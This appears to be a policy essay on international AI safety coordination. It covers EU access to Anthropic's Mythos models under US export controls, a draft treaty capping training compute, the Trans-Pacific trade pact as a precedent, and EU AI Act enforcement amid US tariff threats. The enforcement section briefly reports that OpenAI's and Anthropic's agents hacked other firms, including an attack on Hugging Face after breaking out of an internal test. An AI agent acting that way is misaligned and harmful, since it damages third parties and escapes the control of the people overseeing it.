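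Governments might try to close the first gap by widening the law, so that a company that wants to sell any model must also disclose its strongest internal one. This would apply market power to the whole firm rather than to one product, and would probably produce some honest disclosures. A regulator could fine a company for lying, but it would need a leak or an on-site inspection to detect the lie, and the United States could forbid the inspection. The United States could also order the company not to submit to foreign tests at all, which would force it to choose between breaking American law and losing its foreign customers.

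### Access to Mythos

Several of these problems arose in 2026 with Mythos, a group of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that in the weeks before the April announcement, Anthropic used the first of these models internally to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. During those weeks, a private company knew of ways to break into much of the world's software, and no law about sales would have applied because the model was only being used internally.

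Anthropic then chose not to sell the model. But it published a model card, which is a developer's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the card was 244 pages long and the company's first for a model it did not offer commercially. Anthropic gave access to partners, who were to use the model to fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States.

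This was a sensible precaution, and people in other countries benefited from it. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, so the programme is a fairly pure example of a single best effort. But European governments had no way to check the model for themselves.

In early May the European Commission still had no access to Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesman said it would make sure to get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI had by then given the Commission access to a new model. According to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for Mythos. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)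 reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme.

Around the same time, Anthropic offered access to another 150 companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic said the new partners all had software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable way to choose partners, but Anthropic alone made the choice.

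On 12 June the American government overruled it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic responded by suspending access to both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

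The effects were uneven. Some of the roughly 200 organisations that Anthropic had given the earlier preview kept it, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost its access about two weeks after Anthropic had offered it. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions. By 1 July it had relaxed the controls further and Fable 5 was available worldwide again. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

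European politicians had worried for some time about an American "kill switch" for AI, and a second Fortune (2026) article described the order as the first real use of one. The order set off new calls for Europe to build its own models and data centres. It is defensible, because Mythos could do serious damage in the wrong hands and restricting such a model is roughly what safety advocates ask governments to do. But it restricted access by nationality, and it shut out the European agency that protects the EU's networks. An EU testing law could not have prevented that, since the developer had already agreed to share the model.

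The Commission gained legal power to demand access to models on 2 August, Agence Europe reported, and by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can therefore test even a model that its developer has never generally released. It is unclear why they got access. Anthropic had offered it before the new powers began, and it sells other models in Europe, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

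There are also doubts about how much the tests can achieve. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency has, and that a restricted version with different safeguards exists. It adds that nobody knows what would happen if the testers found a serious problem. The EU could presumably keep the model out of Europe, but Anthropic could still use it in San Francisco.

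### The draft agreement against superintelligence

Only a limit on development would deal with a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for such a limit, a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

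The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. These limits are very strict. President Biden's reporting requirement started at 10²⁶, 100 times the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1, which is already public, took about 4 × 10²⁴.

To enforce the ban, the member states would find the world's AI chips and put them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would have physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at their theoretical peak, 16 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep making more capable models within the limits.

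Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to their proposed agreement. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore be the first members of an executive council, and would bring in other states by offering security and access to computing, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it.

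Their argument shows that a limit fails if either country keeps training, but it leaves open whether other countries could stop them. Others might be able to, because the United States cannot make the best AI chips by itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* tracks three critical inputs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes two of them, the advanced wafers and the packaging that joins the parts of a chip together. The third is a fast kind of memory that comes mostly from South Korea. TSMC depends on Japanese materials and on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. In theory, these four middle-sized economies could cut off new frontier chips to both superpowers.

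China's experience under American export controls, which the Netherlands and Japan have supported, shows that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain can hold back a large country's chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

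It has not held back Chinese models by nearly as much, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Smugglers got those chips through despite US efforts to stop them, and four smaller states would probably do no better.

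An embargo on the United States would also come late, because the chips are already there. At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, in under eight minutes. Real training is slower, but even at a tenth of that speed the site would pass the limit in little more than an hour. Cutting off new chips would slow the growth of American computing and, over some years, shrink it as old chips wore out, but it would not stop anyone from training a frontier model next month. To prevent that, officials have to control how companies use the machines they already own, which requires jurisdiction over those companies.

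The political obstacles are even greater. ASML's machines contain American parts, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that depend on American technology. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for their defence, and American companies are among TSMC's largest customers. In practice, these ties have let the American government decide where the chips go. In January 2026 it began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank IFP.

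Scher and colleagues are right that, for now, a limit on frontier development needs both the United States and China. They give less weight to the countries in the supply chain, although their plan for tracking new chips would have to start in Taiwanese factories. They do leave room on the council for states with specific leverage over AI development. Those states could make a much smaller demand than an embargo, such as a register of where buyers install large numbers of new chips. American companies might accept a register more readily than foreign inspectors. Other governments would then know where the largest training runs could take place, which they now have to estimate from satellite pictures of cooling fans.

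## Completing an agreement after its largest member leaves: the Trans-Pacific trade pact

Japan, one of the countries on which American chip supplies depend, has already led a group of states in finishing a trade agreement that the United States had abandoned. Twelve countries around the Pacific signed the original agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), in February 2016. It would have cut tariffs and set common rules on subjects such as investment, patents and state-owned companies. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, in the first week of his first term. The other eleven countries (Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam) signed a replacement in March 2018, and it took effect by the end of that year.

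The eleven remaining members' success is an encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to continue AI governance without the United States. But some of the reasons they succeeded have no equivalent in AI, which limits how far the precedent applies.

### The 85% rule

Article 30.5 of Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* sets out the original rule on entry into force. If all twelve countries ratified, the pact would take effect 60 days later. If some had not ratified within two years of signing, six or more that had could go ahead, as long as together they accounted for at least 85% of the twelve countries' combined GDP in 2013.

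The United States had about 60% of that GDP and Japan 17%, according to Petri, Plummer and colleagues (2017) in *Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific*. The other eleven members, including Japan, therefore had about 40%, less than half of the required share. If only Japan had stayed out, the total would have been 83%, just short of the threshold. The rule therefore effectively required both countries to join (Huerta-Goldman and Gantz, 2021). It presumably reassured governments such as Vietnam's, which had made concessions mainly to get into the American market and would not have wanted to be bound by them if the United States stayed out.

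The eleven avoided the old rule by writing a new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). It is nine pages long because it incorporates the old text by reference and replaces a few technical articles. New Zealand keeps the official records, and its foreign ministry (MFAT) sets out the new rule in *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, had ratified it. With eleven signatories, both thresholds were six. Dropping the GDP requirement removed the American veto, and Japan gave up its own veto as well.

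Mexico ratified first, in June 2018, followed by Japan, Singapore, Canada and New Zealand. Australia became the sixth on 31 October, and the treaty took effect on 30 December. Vietnam joined two weeks later, but Peru took until 2021, Malaysia until 2022, and Chile and Brunei until 2023. If all eleven countries had been required to ratify first, the treaty would have taken effect four and a half years later than it did.

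Anyone drafting an AI treaty faces the same choice. If the treaty required ratification by states with 85% of the world's AI computing, the United States could block it alone, but China could not. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72%, a larger share than it had of the TPP's GDP, and China about 10%. Such a requirement might be reasonable in a treaty that limits frontier training, which would achieve little without the United States. It would be a mistake in a treaty on incident reports or common tests, where a simple count of ratifications would be enough.

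### The suspended provisions

The eleven also had to decide what to do with clauses they had accepted only because the United States wanted them. They suspended 22 items. A suspended provision stays in the text but has no legal effect until the members agree by consensus to revive it, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *CPTPP suspensions explained*.

Many of the suspensions concern intellectual property. The best known suspended clause, which American negotiators had fought hard for, gave eight years of protection to the test data behind biologic drugs, which are medicines made from living cells. Other suspended clauses would have let foreign companies take some disputes over investment contracts with governments to international arbitration. New Zealand also welcomed the suspension of changes to how its state agency buys medicines, which MFAT had expected to cost NZ$4.5 million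 at first and NZ$2.2 million a year afterwards.

The suspensions affected little of the agreement. According to the Asian Trade Centre's *TPP11 Unpacking the Suspended Provisions*, the original text ran to 622 pages, and most changes outside the intellectual property chapter removed about a sentence from a chapter. In the customs chapter, for example, the eleven remaining members suspended one sentence about duties on express parcels. They left the tariff cuts almost unchanged.

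Suspending these provisions instead of deleting them was partly meant to make it easier for the United States to come back, as is usually said, but it also helped the eleven agree with each other. Petri and colleagues report that most participants thought it risky to reopen the agreement. Vietnam and Malaysia had made difficult commitments in return for access to American buyers, and they now had a fair case for withdrawing some of them. If the eleven had begun to rewrite chapters, every government would have arrived with a list of changes it wanted. By suspending clauses, mostly ones that Washington had asked for, they kept the negotiations short. They had 20 items to suspend by November 2017 and added only two more, on the timing of commitments by Brunei and Malaysia.

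Suspending clauses complicates any American return. Every member has to agree before a suspended clause takes effect again, so each new member adds a government that can refuse.

### How Japan came to lead

In February 2017, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Singapore were making the case for a pact among the remaining eleven members, according to *TPP12 vs TPP11* (2017), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Japan took the lead only later. Its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had said that the TPP would be "meaningless" without the United States, but he changed his mind as an American return came to look unlikely. In April, Japan named a deputy foreign minister as its chief negotiator for the new pact.

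Japan had good reasons to continue. Its parliament had already approved the original agreement, which supported economic reforms the government wanted at home. Petri and colleagues add that Japan hoped to shape international rules, and perhaps to draw the United States back in. Japan's market was also valuable to the other members, since Australian and Canadian exporters could win Japanese customers who might otherwise have bought from Americans.

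Several members were less eager. Vietnam was reluctant at first because it had expected most of its gains to come from American buyers. Canada and Mexico were busy renegotiating their own trade agreement with the United States, and Chile and Peru were giving more attention to a Latin American bloc.

The group stayed together mostly by meeting often. The countries met in Chile in March 2017, in Toronto and Hanoi in May, and then in Hakone and Sydney over the following months. In May the ministers told their officials to work out how to bring the agreement into force quickly. By November they had agreed on what they called the core elements, with four items still open, according to their statement in IP-Watch's *TPP texts show suspended IP provisions* (2017). They signed in Santiago on 8 March 2018.

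### Estimated gains with and without the United States

Petri and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, a standard tool in trade economics, to estimate what the agreement would be worth. The model's equations describe how companies, households and governments buy and sell across 19 sectors and 29 regions, and solving them gives the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The economists first projected the world economy to 2030 with no new trade agreements in the region. They then lowered tariffs and other barriers in the model as each possible agreement would, solved it again, and compared incomes.

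| Agreement | Estimated gain in world income in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Original TPP, with the United States | $492 billion |
| The eleven plus Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan and Thailand | $449 billion |
| RCEP, a looser agreement among 16 Asia-Pacific economies, including China and India | $286 billion |
| The eleven alone | $147 billion |
| United States and Japan alone | $120 billion |

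The American departure removed about 70% of the expected gains. The United States went from a gain of $131 billion to a loss of $2 billion, though nearly all of that difference was income it never got rather than income it lost. The rest of the world's gains fell from $361 billion to $149 billion. Japan, Malaysia and Vietnam kept only a quarter to a third of what they had expected, while Australia, Canada and Mexico did fairly well because they already had trade agreements with the United States. No member was better off with eleven countries than with twelve, but the eleven still gained by going ahead.

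These projections depend on assumptions. For example, the economists assumed that 20% of the benefit from relaxing rules other than tariffs would reach countries outside the pact under the original version, but only 10% under the smaller one. They also assumed normal employment and left out some long-run effects, such as faster growth in knowledge. The economist Kenichi Kawasaki found larger gains with more generous assumptions. In a 2019 policy brief, Petri and Plummer estimated that the gains would rise to $632 billion if China joined.

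Canadian exports to the other members have grown by 26% since 2018, the trade minister says in Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu advances Canada’s trade diversification and expands opportunities for Canadian businesses* (2026). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, if only through inflation, so the figure doesn't settle the matter.

### Members and applicants in 2026

Britain was the first country to join after the original eleven. It signed in July 2023, under a protocol that reused the original agreement's six-ratification rule. If some members had not ratified British entry within 15 months, ratification by Britain and six members would be enough. That deadline passed in October 2024, and British membership began 60 days later with the members that had ratified. Canada was the last member to ratify. *UK secures full access to £13 trillion CPTPP trading bloc* (2026), an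 announcement by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, dates full access to 1 September 2026 and estimates the long-run benefit at around £2 billion a year.

Costa Rica finished its technical talks in May 2026 and was weeks from signing when President Laura Fernández withdrew the country on 28 October. Urías (2026), in *Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse*, reports that farmers feared competition from Australian sugar and beef, New Zealand dairy and Malaysian palm oil. Existing treaties already covered almost all of the country's exports, so joining offered little benefit to outweigh those fears.

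Other countries still want to join. The members opened talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates at a meeting in Hanoi on 27 November, and promised to finish talks with Uruguay soon, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). China, Taiwan, Ecuador and Ukraine have also applied. The European Union has not applied, but it now holds a regular trade and investment dialogue with the group, and its trade commissioner went to Hanoi.

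The pact has done well as a substitute but has so far failed to bring the United States back. The country is neither one of the twelve members nor one of the eight applicants that La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse* counted in November 2026. If it applied now, it would need the approval of every member, including Britain.

### Would the same approach work for AI safety?

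The eleven remaining members started with a finished text that settled their hardest bargains, and Japan and New Zealand had already ratified it. Governments have no comparable text on frontier models. The summit declarations are not binding, the Council of Europe's treaty is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no government has taken up the draft treaty against superintelligence. If governments want binding rules on testing, they will have to negotiate the main terms first, which the eleven had already done. Voluntary work is easier. For example, the network of safety institutes can carry on under its 2024 mission statement, which no parliament has to ratify.

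Members of a trade pact can also keep most of its benefits. Once the CPTPP was in force, Japan charged a lower tariff on Australian beef than on American beef. This gave countries a reason to join and the United States a reason to regret leaving. But in 2019 Japan granted American farmers similar terms in a separate deal, and the United States regained much of what it had lost without rejoining. Most of the benefit of AI safety, by contrast, reaches outsiders, and a country that gets it without joining is in Costa Rica's position, with little reason to accept the burdens of membership.

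On the other hand, leakage means the remaining governments lose less when a large partner leaves. Vietnam's gains shrank because it could no longer sell as much to Americans, but a good test works just as well when fewer countries pay for it.

Governments could create some benefits for members only. They could warn each other early about software flaws that AI models have found, or share computing for safety research. They could also recognise each other's tests, so that a developer whose model passed in Singapore could sell it in Canada without a second test. That last benefit is the most like a tariff cut, and developers might lobby for it.

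The trade pact and an AI agreement differ most in what their members control. A tariff is a tax that a government charges at its own border, so each of the eleven could keep all its promises without anyone else's consent. An agreement among other countries on how American developers train their models would be like an agreement among the eleven to lower American tariffs. But governments control their own testing institutes, what their public services buy, and the conditions for selling in their markets, and an agreement limited to these would be much closer to the trade pact.

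Japan, which led the effort to complete the pact, had more than 40% of the eleven remaining members' combined GDP and a rich market to offer. Some governments, including Britain's, would like to lead on AI safety, but no country outside the United States and China has comparable weight in AI. Such weight matters less for testing, where a leader mainly needs good evaluators and patience. Japan hesitated before taking the lead, which is a reason not to conclude too early that no government will lead on AI safety.

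The United States did not obstruct the eleven remaining members. In 2018 it imposed steel and aluminium tariffs on Japan, Canada and Mexico, but it also imposed them on the European Union, which was not part of the pact, and there is no good evidence that it was punishing anyone for going ahead. It had little reason to, since the others' agreement was estimated to cost the United States only $2 billion. Joint research and voluntary testing cost American companies about as little, so Washington would probably not object to them either. It is less likely to tolerate binding duties on those companies, since the administration has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

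The CPTPP's members no longer seem to take such restraint for granted. In Hanoi they set up a platform for cooperation on economic coercion, though they may have had China in mind as much as the United States. They also agreed to renegotiate their chapter on electronic commerce, which could include a clause on recognising each other's AI tests. The group already has the members, the meetings and a working rule on ratification. Canada says it also took a leading role in talks on digital trade with the EU. So far the group has treated AI mainly as a business matter. Alongside the Hanoi meeting, for example, the Canadian developer Cohere signed a memorandum with FPT, a Vietnamese technology company.

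## European market rules and American trade retaliation

The European Union is only a dialogue partner of the Pacific trade group, but unlike the group, it has a binding law on frontier models. The AI Act applies to American developers because they sell in Europe. The EU can influence foreign firms by setting the conditions for selling in its market, and no government outside the United States and China has more of this market-access leverage. But the United States has leverage too, because European companies sell a great deal to Americans. How much the AI Act adds to AI safety coordination depends on whether developers obey it and whether the EU keeps enforcing it when Washington threatens tariffs.

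### The Brussels effect and frontier models

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide, although the law requires this only in Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the theory in a 2020 book of the same name. For example, in 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers everywhere. The EU did not have to negotiate for this, so the idea appeals to governments that have given up on persuading Washington.

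Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce rules. The rules must be strict, because otherwise companies would follow another country's stricter ones. Whatever the rules cover must be unable to move elsewhere. Making separate versions for different regions must cost companies more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

The EU has about 450 million people, most of them rich by world standards, and a developer that left would lose its customers there to rivals. Some companies have still held products back. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The size of the market gives developers a reason to stay, but they can still delay releases there.

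The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is weaker. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Of these, 34 worked on compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but these posts depend on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office doesn't need thousands of staff to supervise a few developers, but it does need people who can judge whether a developer's tests were any good, and the developers want to hire the same people.

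The AI Act is stricter than President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report their tests. The Act also requires them to reduce the risks they find.

AI developers cannot easily escape European rules by relocating. A chemical company can move its factory to Texas, but an AI developer that moves its offices and computers must still comply if it wants to sell to customers in Germany. The exception is a model that the developer uses only internally, because it has no customers.

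Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. Developers have little reason to train a separate model for Europe, but they can easily vary most of the product built around the model. A developer can switch filters on or off by country, label AI images only for users in Europe, or release a feature there six months later than elsewhere.

Sorting customers by nationality at short notice is harder, which is probably why Anthropic cut off everyone when the American export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from two of its models.

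The Brussels effect should therefore be fairly strong for rules that require developers to test a model and fix the problems they find, and weak for rules on labels, paperwork and release dates. That suits AI safety coordination, which is mostly about testing and fixing models.

### What developers have to do

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of its home country.

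All providers of such models must document them and share some of the documentation with the authorities and with companies that build on the models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties began in August 2025.

The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek-R1 falls below this threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

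The provider must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Ministers named largely the same risks in Seoul in 2024, but providers now have a legal duty to address them. However, the provider runs the tests or chooses who does, and it can release the model without the Commission's permission.

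The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate test. Thirteen independent experts filled in the detail in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for every provider, while the chapter on safety and security is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, evaluate a model against those levels before releasing it, and send the AI Office a report. They also agree to deadlines for a first report on an incident, including two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

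A company has to obey the law and prove that it does whether or not it signs, but signing gives it an easier way to prove it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a decision it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

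Of the largest American developers, only Meta did not sign up to the part of the code that deals with severe risks. This is some evidence that the companies do not find these duties very burdensome, whatever they think of the rest of the code.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, 3% would be more than $10 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to take a model off the market (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026), which is probably the worse threat for most developers.

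### Enforcement so far

In March 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summaries that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the EU found out from a company blog post. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, publicly complained about this and urged the AI Office to be more active.

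The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties.

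Reports differ on how far the Commission has gone since then. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported a case about accidents at AI companies. Relaying that story, Constantin wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. But in late November, Uuk still described the Commission as questioning the two companies in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) that they were expected to face investigative proceedings.

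The October "investigation" was probably informal if proceedings were still expected in December. The Commission has asked questions, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has tested two frontier models, but no developer has yet paid a fine over the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The procedure for fines was still unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

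Four months is a short time for a European regulator. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it, and issued the fine in December 2025. More importantly, Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these accidents at all. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test.

### What the simplification package changed

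In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU digital laws. The part on AI, in force by August 2026, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which companies and public bodies use for sensitive purposes such as hiring people or deciding who gets a loan. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and that those for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

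The package also made the law stricter in one area by banning, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's summary of its original proposal, medium-sized companies would get simpler paperwork, and the AI Office would take over supervising many systems built on general-purpose models.

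The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the proposal did not directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers over those models. Those powers took effect on the original date.

### Threats from Washington

American officials have threatened the EU many times over its digital rules, but seldom over the AI Act. They have mostly objected to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms; the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content; and the taxes that some member states, including France, charge on the local revenue of big digital companies.

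In February 2025, Trump issued a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology firms. In April, the American mission to the EU turned to AI and sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice, but the Commission published the code anyway.

On 27 July 2025 the United States and the EU reached a trade deal that capped most American tariffs on European goods at 15%. In a joint statement the next month they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make heavy users of bandwidth such as Netflix pay telecoms companies. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, but it did not promise to change any of its main digital laws.

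Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries with digital taxes or market rules. He said these policies gave "a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", a phrase that ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, later quoted with approval. The complaint is weak when applied to the AI Act, because the Act covers Chinese and American providers on the same terms.

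In December 2025, shortly after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative's office named European firms that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market. It warned that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI among the firms named. Mistral, Europe's best-known frontier developer, had nothing to do with the fine.

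A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from getting American visas. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others ran organisations that campaign against hate and disinformation online. The department gave censorship of Americans as its reason.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the trade representative investigate foreign practices that unfairly burden American business and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes the cases that followed in March against 16 economies, including the EU. These cases concerned excess manufacturing capacity and were unrelated to digital rules.

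In April Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress that he hoped to see "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea had already promised in its trade deal with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policy. Such promises weaken another form of the Brussels effect, in which foreign governments copy European laws, because a government that has made one will be more hesitant to pass its own version.

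Greer also said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). A month later 25 members of Congress urged him to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026).

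The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act two days after that letter became public. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer replied that the EU's fines on Google by then exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, more than many member states contribute to it (Feng, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). He also said that the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into the fines (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026) and said he expected to impose large tariffs soon. It is unclear whether the trade representative has formally opened the investigation.

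Of these steps, only the April 2025 letter was specifically about rules for AI models, and it contained no tariff threat. The most likely reason is that safety tests cost frontier developers little, and most of the big American ones had agreed to them, whereas the platform laws restrict how Google and Apple make their profits.

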